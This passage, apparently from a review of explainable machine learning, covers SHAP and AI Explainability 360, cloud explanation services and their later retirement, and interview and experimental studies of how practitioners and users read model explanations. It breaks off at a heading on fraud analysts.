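SHAP is still under active development. It had no releases for almost 13 months after June 2022, while users fixed bugs in a separate copy of the code. The project merged their work in July 2023 and has released new versions regularly since, including version 0.54.1 in October 2026.

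Additions to SHAP since 2020 include explanations for transformer language models, faster calculations on GPUs, and a method that hides related features together to avoid unrealistic inputs. In 2026, the library added support for Python 3.15 and dropped two large dependencies. Much of the other recent work keeps it compatible with new versions of XGBoost, LightGBM and Python.

AI Explainability 360 moved in 2020 to the LF AI Foundation, an independent open-source foundation, which announced the move in *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020). IBM's researchers planned a version 0.2.2 for December 2021, with four new methods based on counterfactuals and influence functions. Trusted-AI's *Releases* page lists no version between 0.2.1 and 0.3.0, and the notes for 0.3.0 don't include those four methods. That release added versions of LIME and integrated gradients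 for time series, another rule learner, and a method that finds the most similar real case with a different prediction.

Version 0.3.0 of AI Explainability 360 was still the latest in May 2026. Most of its components need Python 3.10, but those for SHAP, CEM and ProfWeight need Python 3.6, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2021. Its installation guide warns that components with different requirements may not work in the same environment. A bank that wanted to follow the 2020 paper's example would therefore need one installation to run ProtoDash for the loan officer and another to run CEM for the applicant.

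## Explainability services on cloud platforms

Companies that used the open-source libraries had to connect the explanation code to their own data and models. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Amazon's customers did this before the company built its own service. Engineers wrote custom code to join several packages, repeated the tests by hand once a model was in use, and collected screenshots for risk teams, auditors and regulators. Between 2018 and 2020, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon each added explanations to the platforms where customers already ran their models, so customers could request an explanation much as they requested a prediction.

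### One request on Google's service

Google launched Cloud Explainable AI on 21 November 2019 and later made it part of its Vertex AI platform. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* uses the example of a neural network that predicts the duration of a bike ride from the weather and earlier rides. An ordinary request returns the predicted duration in minutes, and a request for an explanation also returns an attribution for each feature, such as the temperature or the start time.

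The customer first has to configure the model:

1. Choose a baseline. In the bike example, the reference is the median ride duration.
2. Choose a method. Sampled Shapley works with any model, integrated gradients needs a neural network or another model with gradients, and XRAI ranks regions of a picture.
3. Choose how much computation to spend. For sampled Shapley, Google Cloud allows between 1 and 50 paths, each of which is one order of adding the features. For XRAI, Google Cloud allows between 1 and 100 steps from the baseline to the input and suggests starting with 50.

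If the model predicts 20 minutes for this ride and 12 for the baseline, the service divides the 8-minute difference among the features. It also returns an approximation error, and a lower error means more precise attributions. For XRAI, Google recommends adding steps until the attributions sum to the difference between the two predictions within an acceptable margin.

This check works for methods based on integrated gradients, but it can't detect sampling error in Shapley values, because each sampled path runs from the baseline to the actual input and its changes always add up to exactly 8 minutes.

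In the sickness score example, for a patient with both symptoms and a symptom-free baseline, each path gives fever either +5 or −3, and the correct average is +1. With ten independent random paths, fever gets a negative value about 17% of the time. With 50 paths, the most that Google allows, this still happens about 3% of the time. The attributions for fever and cough add up to 2 in every case, so their sum does not reveal the error.

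More accurate explanations require more runs of the model. In sampled Shapley, each path needs roughly one run per feature, so 50 paths with 20 features take about 1,000 runs. Halving the random error takes four times as many paths. Each step of integrated gradients needs one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of features, which is why Google recommends it for models with many inputs. According to Google Cloud's *Explainable AI*, Google did not charge extra for explanations, but customers paid for the additional computing time.

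Google Cloud's *Improve explanations for AutoML image classification* describes all its attribution methods as variants of Shapley values that get closer to the exact values with more steps or paths. However, integrated gradients converges to the Aumann–Shapley value as the number of steps increases. Where that differs from the Shapley value, as it does for the minimum of two inputs, adding steps cannot eliminate the difference.

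Google later added explanations by example. The service uses the network's internal representation to search a dataset, usually the training data, for the cases most similar to the input. In Google's illustration, a network mistakes a bird in silhouette for a plane, and the most similar training pictures are all dark silhouettes of planes. The developer can respond by collecting more silhouettes of birds, which a heat map over the bird's pixels wouldn't suggest.

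### What the other providers built

| Service | Launch | Explanations for tabular data | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM AI OpenScale, later Watson OpenScale | December 2018 | Factors behind a decision; contrastive explanations | Contrastive explanations cover few types of model |
| Microsoft Azure Machine Learning interpretability | 2019 | TreeSHAP applied to a surrogate | Explains an imitation of the model |
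| Google Cloud Explainable AI | November 2019 | Sampled Shapley or integrated gradients | Results depend on the customer's settings |
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | December 2020 | Kernel SHAP | Slow on large datasets |

IBM (2018) announced a service in September that would explain decisions "as the decisions are being made". The company introduced the AI OpenScale name in October (IBM, *New open and scalable platform makes it easy to use AI*, 2018) and released the product on 14 December (SiliconANGLE, *IBM rolls out new platform to address bias in AI decision making*, 2018). A dashboard showed business users the factors behind a recommendation and the model's confidence. The product could also monitor models that ran on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. *IBM Watson OpenScale*, a review by the analyst firm KuppingerCole, lists as a weakness that contrastive explanations were scarce outside structured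 data and two-way decisions.

Microsoft avoids the heavy computation of Kernel SHAP by training a tree ensemble to imitate the customer's model and then running TreeSHAP on the imitation. The resulting Shapley values explain the imitation, so their quality depends on how well it matches the original. Even if the match is close, the imitation might use race where the original uses only postcode, which is the mistake Rudin saw in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. This is a serious weakness when checking whether a model relies on sensitive features, which is one of the uses Microsoft recommends.

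Microsoft's options for images include guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Microsoft says guided backpropagation makes Guided Grad-CAM's maps "meaningful and interpretable". Adebayo and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2018, because the maps hardly changed when they randomised the network's weights.

Amazon chose Kernel SHAP mainly because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so one implementation could serve every model on the platform. Hardt and colleagues knew that TreeSHAP was faster for trees and accepted the loss of speed. Clarify starts temporary copies of the model and sends its queries to them, so that explanations don't slow down live predictions. The team measured the cost on a credit dataset of 1,000 applications, which it enlarged by repeating cases:

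| Predictions explained | Minutes on one machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | $0.13 |
| 10,000 | 90 | $0.71 |
| 100,000 | 811 | $6.43 |

The price is low, but the job took 811 minutes, or more than 13 hours. Using two machines for the calculation and two for the model cut this to 3 hours and 17 minutes. The speedup was more than fourfold because the single-machine version had left some processor cores idle. Most customers ran much smaller jobs, and half of the explanation jobs finished within five minutes.

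In Clarify's first few months, 64% of its jobs computed feature attributions and the rest computed measures of bias. AutoPilot, an Amazon tool that builds models automatically, produced 54% of the attribution jobs after Amazon connected it to Clarify in March 2021. Because many explanations were generated automatically, the number of jobs is a poor guide to how many people wanted or read them.

Smaller companies sold similar products. H2O.ai and DataRobot included explanations in software that trains models automatically, while Fiddler specialised in explaining and monitoring models that customers had already built. When Google's service appeared, the Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri said in TechTarget's *Google Cloud Explainable AI aims to clear up outputs* that almost every vendor of machine-learning tools had or planned a similar feature.

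### The What-If Tool

Google also offered a way to examine a model without computing attributions. Google Research's *The What-If Tool* introduced a visual interface for testing a model without writing code. Robinson and Wexler's *Introducing the What-If Tool for Cloud AI Platform models* connected it to models on Google's cloud. Its example model approves or rejects mortgage applications. A user can open one application, change any value and run the model again, or plot how the prediction changes as one feature varies.

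The tool can also find the nearest counterfactual, here meaning the most similar case in the dataset with a different prediction. Because it is a real case, it avoids the unrealistic values that Wachter and colleagues' search sometimes produced. However, it may differ from the applicant in many features, and a small dataset may contain nobody similar.

Another screen splits the dataset by a feature, such as sex, and compares the model's performance across the groups. This is a more direct way to investigate fairness than attribution, because a model can make more mistakes about women even when sex has a small attribution.

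### Alerts when attributions change

After deployment, a model may meet different kinds of cases from those in its training data. Clarify can recompute the attributions on recent data, for example every hour, and alert the customer if the ranking of the features has changed. The ranking uses each feature's average absolute SHAP value. To compare it with the ranking from before launch, Clarify uses a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG):

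nDCG = [ Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ] / [ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ]

Here fᵢ is the feature in position i of the original ranking, f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the new one, and a is a feature's original importance. The logarithm gives the most weight to changes near the top. An unchanged ranking scores 1, and Clarify sends an alert if the score falls below 0.90.

Suppose a lending model's original importances are 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debts and 0.2 for age:

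| New ranking | nDCG | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debts, age | 1.00 | No |
| Debts, income, age | 0.91 | No |
| Age, income, debts | 0.84 | Yes |

Debts can overtake income as the most important feature without causing an alert. The score also stays the same if the order of features does, even if income's importance falls until it is barely ahead of debts. It doesn't reflect the direction of a feature's effect either, so a feature that used to raise most predictions could start lowering them unnoticed.

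False alarms are also possible. Clarify's bias alerts use a 95% confidence interval to allow for small samples, but its attribution alert only compares the score with 0.90. Even a real change in the ranking doesn't mean the model has become less accurate, because the same model will produce different average attributions for a different mix of applicants. The alert is best treated as a reason to inspect the data. Monitoring accounted for 42% of all Clarify jobs, split evenly between attributions and bias.

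### Sales claims and stated limits

All four companies marketed explanations as a way to earn trust and satisfy regulators. IBM offered its records for compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Microsoft recommended its explanations for completing a regulatory audit, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, listed audits and trust among the uses of SHAP. Google promised on its product page that its tools would help "detect and resolve bias" and increase users' trust.

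The companies offered little evidence for these claims. IBM (2021) cited a survey it had commissioned, in which 84% of AI professionals agreed that consumers are more likely to choose a company that is open about its AI and has an ethical framework for it. The survey measured what professionals believe about consumers and didn't test whether an explanation makes anyone's trust more accurate. Frey (2019), in *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, quoted four customers who welcomed Google's service, but none described a specific problem it had found.

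Google's technical documentation was unusually frank and gave a much less favourable impression of the service than the product page did. In *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI*, Google Cloud warns that attributions alone can't establish whether a model is fair, unbiased or of sound quality. It adds that attributions could "change dramatically" with more steps or paths, and that a different baseline can change both their values and their interpretation.

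Google's attribution methods give zero to a feature that the model uses if the input and the baseline have the same value for it. Google's caution that an attribution merely shows whether the model is using a feature therefore still overstates what attributions show.

The wording of Google's launch post has also changed. AI Business' *Google Cloud tackles adoption roadblocks with AI explainability toolkit* quoted Frey's post as describing AI "that's fair, responsible and trustworthy". The version now on Google's site refers instead to AI "aligned with our AI Principles".

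According to AWS's *Model Explainability*, different people may compare the same event with different alternatives. A rejected loan applicant may want a comparison with people who were approved, while a risk officer may want one with the average applicant, so no single baseline would suit both.

Andrew Moore, then Google's chief scientist for cloud AI, gave the most concrete example of a benefit. The Register's *Explain yourself, mister* reports that Google had trained a model to detect lung cancer in chest X-rays, and it performed better than the researchers had thought possible. When they used the explanation tools to see why, they found that the model was relying on light marks a doctor had made to show where the tumour was in many of the positive training examples, so Google pulled back the launch.

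Moore gave no figures, and the case suited attribution well. The team was already looking for a fault because the results were suspiciously good, and the marks occupied a small area that a heat map could highlight. A fault spread over the whole picture, such as a difference in brightness between two hospitals' scanners, would have been harder to see. Moore called explainability "not a panacea" and described Google's product as a diagnostic aid for "a knowledgeable data scientist". He also asked every customer to read the accompanying white paper, which covers dangers such as mistaking correlation for causation.

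### The services in 2026

| Service | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| IBM Watson OpenScale | On sale, separately or as part of watsonx.governance |
| Azure Machine Learning interpretability | Available in the Responsible AI dashboard; older version removed |
| Google's Vertex Explainable AI | Deprecated; shuts down on 16 March 2027 |
| What-If Tool | No release since October 2021 |
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | Closed to new customers since 30 July 2026 |

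IBM has kept its OpenScale product and moved it into a wider business. IBM's *Watson OpenScale* describes watsonx.governance as covering generative AI as well as older kinds of models. The three OpenScale releases listed for 2025 in IBM's *What's new and changed in Watson OpenScale* were mostly bug and security fixes.

In the support thread *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, Smith (2025) asked why the explanation charts had vanished. A Microsoft moderator replied that the company had retired the feature that March and directed users to the Responsible AI dashboard. Microsoft also ended support for the first version of its Azure Machine Learning development kit on 30 June 2026, which led one software company to drop its connection to the service, according to Board's *Azure ML*.

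By April 2025, Google had shut down AutoML Tables and AI Platform Prediction, the two products on which it had launched its explanation features. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and suggested the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries as alternatives. The What-If Tool's code remains public but was last changed in September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

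AWS is keeping Clarify running for existing customers but plans no new features. It has also closed Model Monitor, the service that schedules the attribution alerts, to new customers. AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends the SHAP library, which it calls "the same engine", along with separate tools for calculating bias, storing results and sending alerts. AWS publishes example code for connecting them, but customers must again do the integration work that Clarify was supposed to remove.

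Customers who switch between Clarify and the `shap` library may also get different SHAP values. Clarify runs Kernel SHAP against a chosen baseline, while `shap.Explainer` selects TreeSHAP for a tree model and may handle absent features differently. A bank that compared its new values with the old reference ranking could therefore get an alert even if neither its model nor its applicants had changed.

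## How organisations used the tools

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations to find out who read explanations and how they used them. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance who didn't yet use explanation tools, and they described what they wanted from such tools. The other thirty or so, at about twenty organisations, described what their organisations had tried.

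Feature attribution was by far the most common technique, usually in the form of Shapley values. The engineers who built the models were the most common readers of the explanations, followed by domain experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The people the models were used to assess hardly ever saw an explanation. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, six used feature attribution and five had engineers as readers.

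The study's sample leans towards organisations with an interest in explainability. Most of those that described their deployments belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, and three authors were affiliated with it. Fiddler, which sells explanation software, led the interviews about what data scientists wanted and employed one author, Ankur Taly, who had helped to invent integrated gradients. Another author worked at IBM. These authors had reason to present the tools as useful, so their finding that explanations rarely reached the public is easier to believe. But the study can't show how common the tools were among organisations in general.

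No interviewee reported deploying a global method, but the study focused on local methods, and its examples of global ones were techniques such as using a simple model to imitate the whole of a complex one. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies and found that they commonly used a plainer global summary, a ranking of features by overall importance, which they shared with colleagues.

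Hong and colleagues describe interpretability as work that people in different roles do together. Builders make the model and connect it to the company's data. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for faults in the model. Consumers, such as doctors and bank staff, use its output. The work starts with the choice of features, before a model exists, and continues after launch. The researchers found interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, and 17 of the 22 were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so the study mostly gives the builders' view of what the other groups need.

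Four uses recur in these interviews:

| Use | Usual readers | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Engineers who built the model | Why does it get these cases wrong? |
| Validation | Risk analysts, auditors, domain experts | Does it rely on sensible features? |
| Monitoring | Engineers who run the model | Has the data changed in a way that matters? |
| Talking to customers | Loan officers, support staff, applicants | Why did the bank refuse this loan? |

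### Debugging

Data scientists without explanation tools mostly wanted them for debugging. They hoped to learn why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. One had a model with 60 features and suspected that five would work as well.

Engineers at a company that detected drivers' facial expressions in video used heat maps to check whether a smile detector relied on the mouth. They also trained a detector for raised cheeks on the same pictures with different labels. Its heat maps showed that it too relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. This was a fault in the cheek detector, though acceptable in the smile detector.

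The engineers could inspect the heat maps for one video, but they had about 100 million frames. They wanted to know what the false alarms had in common. Averaging the maps didn't help, because a given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. An average attribution is meaningful for tabular data, where the income column means income in every row. The company considered grouping similar heat maps automatically, but somebody would still have had to look at each group and label it. As a partial solution for detecting drowsiness, it trained separate networks to recognise signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then fitted a simple model to their outputs so that people could understand the last step.

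Quality-assurance teams at two organisations that moderated online content tested their models by searching for the smallest change to a picture or post that would alter the model's output. For pictures, a larger average change meant that the model was harder to evade. For posts, the team used gradients to rank the words and altered the highest-ranked ones first. This is a relatively safe use of attribution, because the team can check the ranking immediately by seeing whether changing those words alters the output.

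Many of the builders Hong and colleagues interviewed had experimented with LIME and SHAP to understand particular predictions, but they were generally uneasy about relying on them. A data scientist in finance called LIME "highly volatile" because its results changed with the random seed and the choice of features. SHAP gave this person consistent results, but they didn't consider that proof that it was good enough. Builders relied heavily on test cases where they and the domain experts already knew what the model should do. They also spent much of their time comparing versions of a model and had no established tools for doing so.

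Arya and colleagues at IBM report a more favourable case in their own account of AI Explainability 360. The IT division of a large corporation had a model that sorted customer complaints into a few hundred categories with nearly 95% accuracy, but staff distrusted it because they couldn't explain its mistakes. The researchers report that experts judged about 80% of the explanations of misclassified complaints from IBM's contrastive method, CEM, to be reasonable, compared with 40% from an earlier method similar to LIME.

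That is a large difference, but the account omits the number of complaints, the number of experts, and whether the experts knew which method had produced each explanation. The experts said that the explanations usually made the mistakes look acceptable, which increased their trust in the system. But an explanation can seem "reasonable" and increase trust without being faithful to what the model computed, and the complaint would still be in the wrong category.

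### Validation before launch

Banks have to check a model before they use it. Under SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk, they should assess whether the model is conceptually sound, monitor it, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Data scientists therefore have to satisfy internal risk and legal teams, and several hoped explanations would help.

One organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. Before launch, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values to check that the model relied on the features a person would use for the same task. This check can reveal that a model depends on something absurd. But the organisation preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations didn't fit human intuition. LIME's instability is a good reason to distrust it, but a surprising explanation may be correct if the model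 has learned something surprising. If analysts choose a method because its explanations match their expectations, their review is less likely to find faults in the model.

In three of the eight listed deployments (lending, insurance and content moderation), organisations judged the explanations by completeness, meaning whether the attributions add up correctly. This test can't reveal sampling errors in Shapley values. These three deployments were also the only ones with readers outside engineering.

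Hong and colleagues found in interviews that validation often began before a model was built. In heavily regulated industries, model builders and auditors together wrote a document explaining each feature and why using it wouldn't break the law. A data engineer at a major bank said that involving the compliance team this early made it easier to win its trust later.

Trust between colleagues had practical benefits. A data scientist who had spent nearly ten years building customer models gave internal auditors plots and other information to pass on to their superiors. As the auditors grew more comfortable, they allowed more freedom in the choice of models and required less monitoring. This may be sensible given a good record, but explanations that persuade auditors to relax their checks need to be accurate. A user-experience researcher in the same study worried that people were trusting AI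 because those around them did, and then building further systems on the assumption that it was trustworthy.

Arya and colleagues describe helping a large financial institution to train a new team in explanation methods. The team wanted to answer four questions about each model:

- Which features matter most in general?
- Which features drove a particular decision?
- What small change would alter the decision?
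- Do similar inputs get the same decision?

AI Explainability 360 had at least one method for each question, but this is limited evidence of its coverage because the toolkit had inspired some of the questions. The reported benefit was that the team gained expertise, and the account doesn't mention any fault that the team found in a model. A financial regulator also consulted IBM's researchers while considering how to update its rules on explanations, hoping that some of the toolkit's techniques could form a basis for the new rules.

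A readable model can make validation easier. FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to predict whether people would repay loans secured on their homes, and to explain the predictions. Data scientists who knew the field saw the explanations without the predictions and tried to work out what each model had predicted. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. IBM's entry scored highest. It was a readable model with two rules of three conditions each, rather than a post-hoc explanation of another model. It was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. FICO didn't publish the scores, so the size of IBM's lead is unknown, but the result supports Rudin's view that lenders often don't need a black box.

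### Monitoring after launch

People often wanted monitoring but did not have it. The data scientists without explanation tools worried that applicants or customers would change after launch. One organisation could already measure how far each feature had drifted, but wanted to know which drifting features had a large effect on the model. Attributions are useful for this because a large change in a feature that the model barely uses may not matter. Amazon's Clarify later offered related alerts.

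Explaining the model is only part of the job, because errors can also come from the incoming data or the surrounding software. Hong and colleagues found that builders often couldn't tell which of the three was the cause. One data scientist described such confusion after a colleague had said to reuse the settings from last time. A data engineer at a bank had to watch for errors caused by changes in the incoming data, and recalculating two years of history could take days. SHAP values might show that a feature's contribution had jumped, but not whether customers had changed or somebody had started recording the feature in different units.

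### Talking to customers

Companies had strong reasons to explain decisions to customers. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' study needed to give reasons for its underwriting decisions, and another had to answer complaints. At a bank in Hong and colleagues' study, staff needed a justification when the bank refused a customer a loan. They also wanted to know what would turn the refusal into an approval, because they had an interest in granting more loans. Another interviewee said that sales staff were often more curious about refusals than the customers were.

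The organisation that used Shapley values for credit risk converted them into percentages for customer-support staff. A typical explanation was that "55% of the decision was decided by your age", with a note that age was positively correlated with the outcome. The organisation did not yet show these explanations to applicants, but hoped to do so eventually.

Each percentage is a feature's share of the total absolute contribution. Contributions of +3 and −2 become 60% and 40%, and so do contributions of +0.3 and −0.2, although the first pair moves the prediction ten times as far. The percentages also leave out the baseline. The note about correlation is wrong in general. In a model where risk falls with age, being 20 can raise a person's predicted risk, which gives age a positive Shapley value even though it is negatively correlated with risk.

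An insurer wanted to show drivers how it had priced similar people. It used influence functions to find the past drivers who had most affected a prediction, but the calculation was too slow to use with customers. When the company let it finish, many of the most influential drivers were outliers who were unlike the customer and came up for everyone, much as the 8-day stay dominated the hospital example. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding important training examples, but only this insurer had deployed them.

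Counterfactuals looked more promising because customers can understand them easily. One organisation was developing them to flag errors in applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and tell applicants how to correct them. It used the training data and limits set by domain experts to avoid impossible suggestions. The listed audience was still engineers, who also used the distance to the nearest counterfactual to compare how robust different models were. The method came from an earlier paper by two of Bhatt's co-authors, so this favourable description isn't independent.

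Several obstacles kept explanations away from the public:

- **Disagreement with experts.** Organisations treated expert judgement as the standard, and some had experts check each explanation before a user saw it.
- **Correlation.** An explanation may show a pattern in the data that has nothing to do with cause, and customers could easily misread it as advice.
- **Speed.** Some methods took too long to give an answer while the customer waited.
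- **Realism.** It was hard to find counterfactuals that a real person could achieve.
- **Privacy.** Three organisations raised the risk that explanations could reveal information about the model or its training data.
- **Purpose.** Organisations often had no clear idea of what an explanation was for. One research scientist said that senior managers promoted explainability strongly, and it sometimes became a box to tick.

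Better algorithms could help with speed and perhaps with realism, but they wouldn't help an organisation work out what its customers need to know. The first obstacle is also hard to interpret, because when an expert disagrees with an explanation, the explanation, the model or the expert may be wrong. An organisation that holds back every explanation its experts dispute will also hold back those that correctly reveal a bad model.

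Professionals who used a model's output had their own requirements. A data scientist in health care told Hong and colleagues that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 features, or even for the top ten if they couldn't act on them. The doctors wanted to see the five things they always looked at, and it took several discussions to settle what the screen should show. Interviews with builders can't show whether readers understood such displays correctly.

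### Learning about the world from a model

Some companies cared less about a model's predictions than about what they could learn from it. A social-media company built a model to find out which features of its service were associated with users coming back. A manufacturer wanted to know why oil pumps failed so it could prevent future failures.

The clearest financial benefit in IBM's account comes from a semiconductor manufacturer. The company had a model that estimated the quality of chips during etching, when direct measurement would have been slow and expensive, but its engineers wanted a decision tree they could read. IBM's researchers used ProfWeight and an accurate neural network to raise the tree's performance by about 13%. The tree's most important features included certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began to control some of these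 more tightly, and Arya and colleagues report that the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

This is better evidence than a survey of opinions, because the factory could count the wafers. The improvement is also valuable, since a 1% increase in yield can be worth billions of dollars in this industry. But the report comes from the toolkit's makers and describes no comparison with a production line whose controls were left unchanged, so other changes may have contributed. The benefit also came from a readable tree, so the case is only weak evidence for LIME or SHAP.

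### Later evidence

The tools were common in British finance by 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI used some explanation method. Feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%) were the most popular, and over half of the firms used at least three methods. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all AI uses, more than any other type of model, which probably made SHAP more popular because TreeSHAP explains such models quickly. The survey counted firms, so it doesn't show how many of their models had explanations or who read them.

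The work also became more organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. In studies from before 2022, staff typically improvised explanations without clear guidance. Studies since 2023 more often describe formal goals, internal audits and people explicitly responsible for explanations. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with practitioners, and only two of the studies ran controlled experiments.

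People who used explanation methods were not necessarily satisfied with them. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts in language technology, most of them in industry, between December 2023 and September 2024 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. Eight used SHAP, seven used LIME and six used gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. Only four considered their methods sufficient for their goals. The researchers had looked for people with experience of explanation methods, and 14 of the 94 they first contacted were interested in taking part. Such a group is probably more enthusiastic than average, which makes the low satisfaction more striking, though 15 people are too few for a reliable percentage.

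Most of the experts wanted explanations to justify a model's decisions and earn users' trust, and several also used them for debugging. They valued explanations that were simple and faithful to the model, but had no agreed way to measure faithfulness or compare methods. The problem extended beyond language technology. In a survey reported by *Position* (2026), 44% of practitioners didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. The language experts also complained of poorly maintained libraries and slow calculations. Their usual methods required too much computation to be practical for large language models.

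## Whether explanations helped the people who read them

An explanation can help readers understand a model, help them make better decisions with it, or increase their trust in it. Researchers test understanding by asking people to predict the model's output or find its faults, and they judge decisions by their accuracy, speed or financial results. Trust is easy to measure with a questionnaire but hard to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. Experiments that measured these outcomes separately found that one can rise without the others.

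### Data scientists reading the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists, the people most likely to use explanation tools. They interviewed six at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise for 11 data scientists. The exercise used 1994 census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants had a readable generalised additive model from InterpretML, and five had SHAP plots of a tree ensemble.

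| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | A question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model after seeing 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |
| Missing values | The average age, 38, replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns recorded education | 3 of 11 |
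| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours came in bands such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted. The two that most people noticed could be found with little help from the plots, since anyone might doubt a model trained on 1994 data. Participants noticed the other four in only 11 of 44 attempts. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the false spike at age 38 and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available. Nobody did the exercise without a tool, so it is unclear whether the plots helped or hindered.

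Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and tools. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment. Across all the groups, about two thirds gave it a favourable deployment rating.

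When asked what the score axis represented, only 5.6% of participants described it accurately for plots of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for plots of the whole model. About half misunderstood the axis completely, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

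People answered more questions correctly about the readable model's plots than about SHAP's, and they felt more confident and reported less mental effort. This supports the case for readable models, although one of the researchers, Caruana, helped write InterpretML.

### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readable models help people catch errors. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Within each experiment, everyone judged the same apartments and all versions of the model gave almost identical predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers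 presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. Both groups would have made better estimates if they had accepted their model's predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

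People who saw the weights probably did worse because of information overload, with the weights drawing their attention away from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse. In the fourth, those who saw the weights again did worse, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message warned people about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These results suggest that asking people for their own judgement first and flagging unusual cases are simple safeguards.

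The experiments tested the weights of a linear model, not LIME or SHAP, and the participants were not property experts. But a SHAP plot also adds numbers to the screen, so it could distract people in the same way. Readable models also have limits. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) found in a study of 1,000 people that they worked out a model's output less accurately when it required more operations.

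### Teams of people and AI

Several earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI alone would have done better than people using its advice. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the AI, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. When the AI is this much better, anything that makes people follow it will improve their accuracy, even if they have no good reason to trust it.

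The same problem affects a study by SHAP's developers, in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors' AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.78 when they had a model's predictions and SHAP explanations, while the model's own AUC was 0.81. But the doctors never saw the predictions without the explanations, so the study doesn't show that the explanations contributed to the improvement.

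Bansal and colleagues, who included LIME's main author, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people, about 100 per condition, to classify beer reviews or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for the reviews, chosen either by LIME or by a researcher, and a short written argument for the logic questions.

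| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with LIME highlights for the AI's answer | 88% |

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but no explanation helped significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. Explaining the AI's chosen answer generally made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there.

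On beer reviews, 53% of participants found a researcher's highlights useful, compared with 38% for the same type of explanation from LIME, but their accuracy was no higher. The researchers also showed people the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly. Doubting the AI could help them only if they found the right answer themselves.

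### Fraud analysts with real cases

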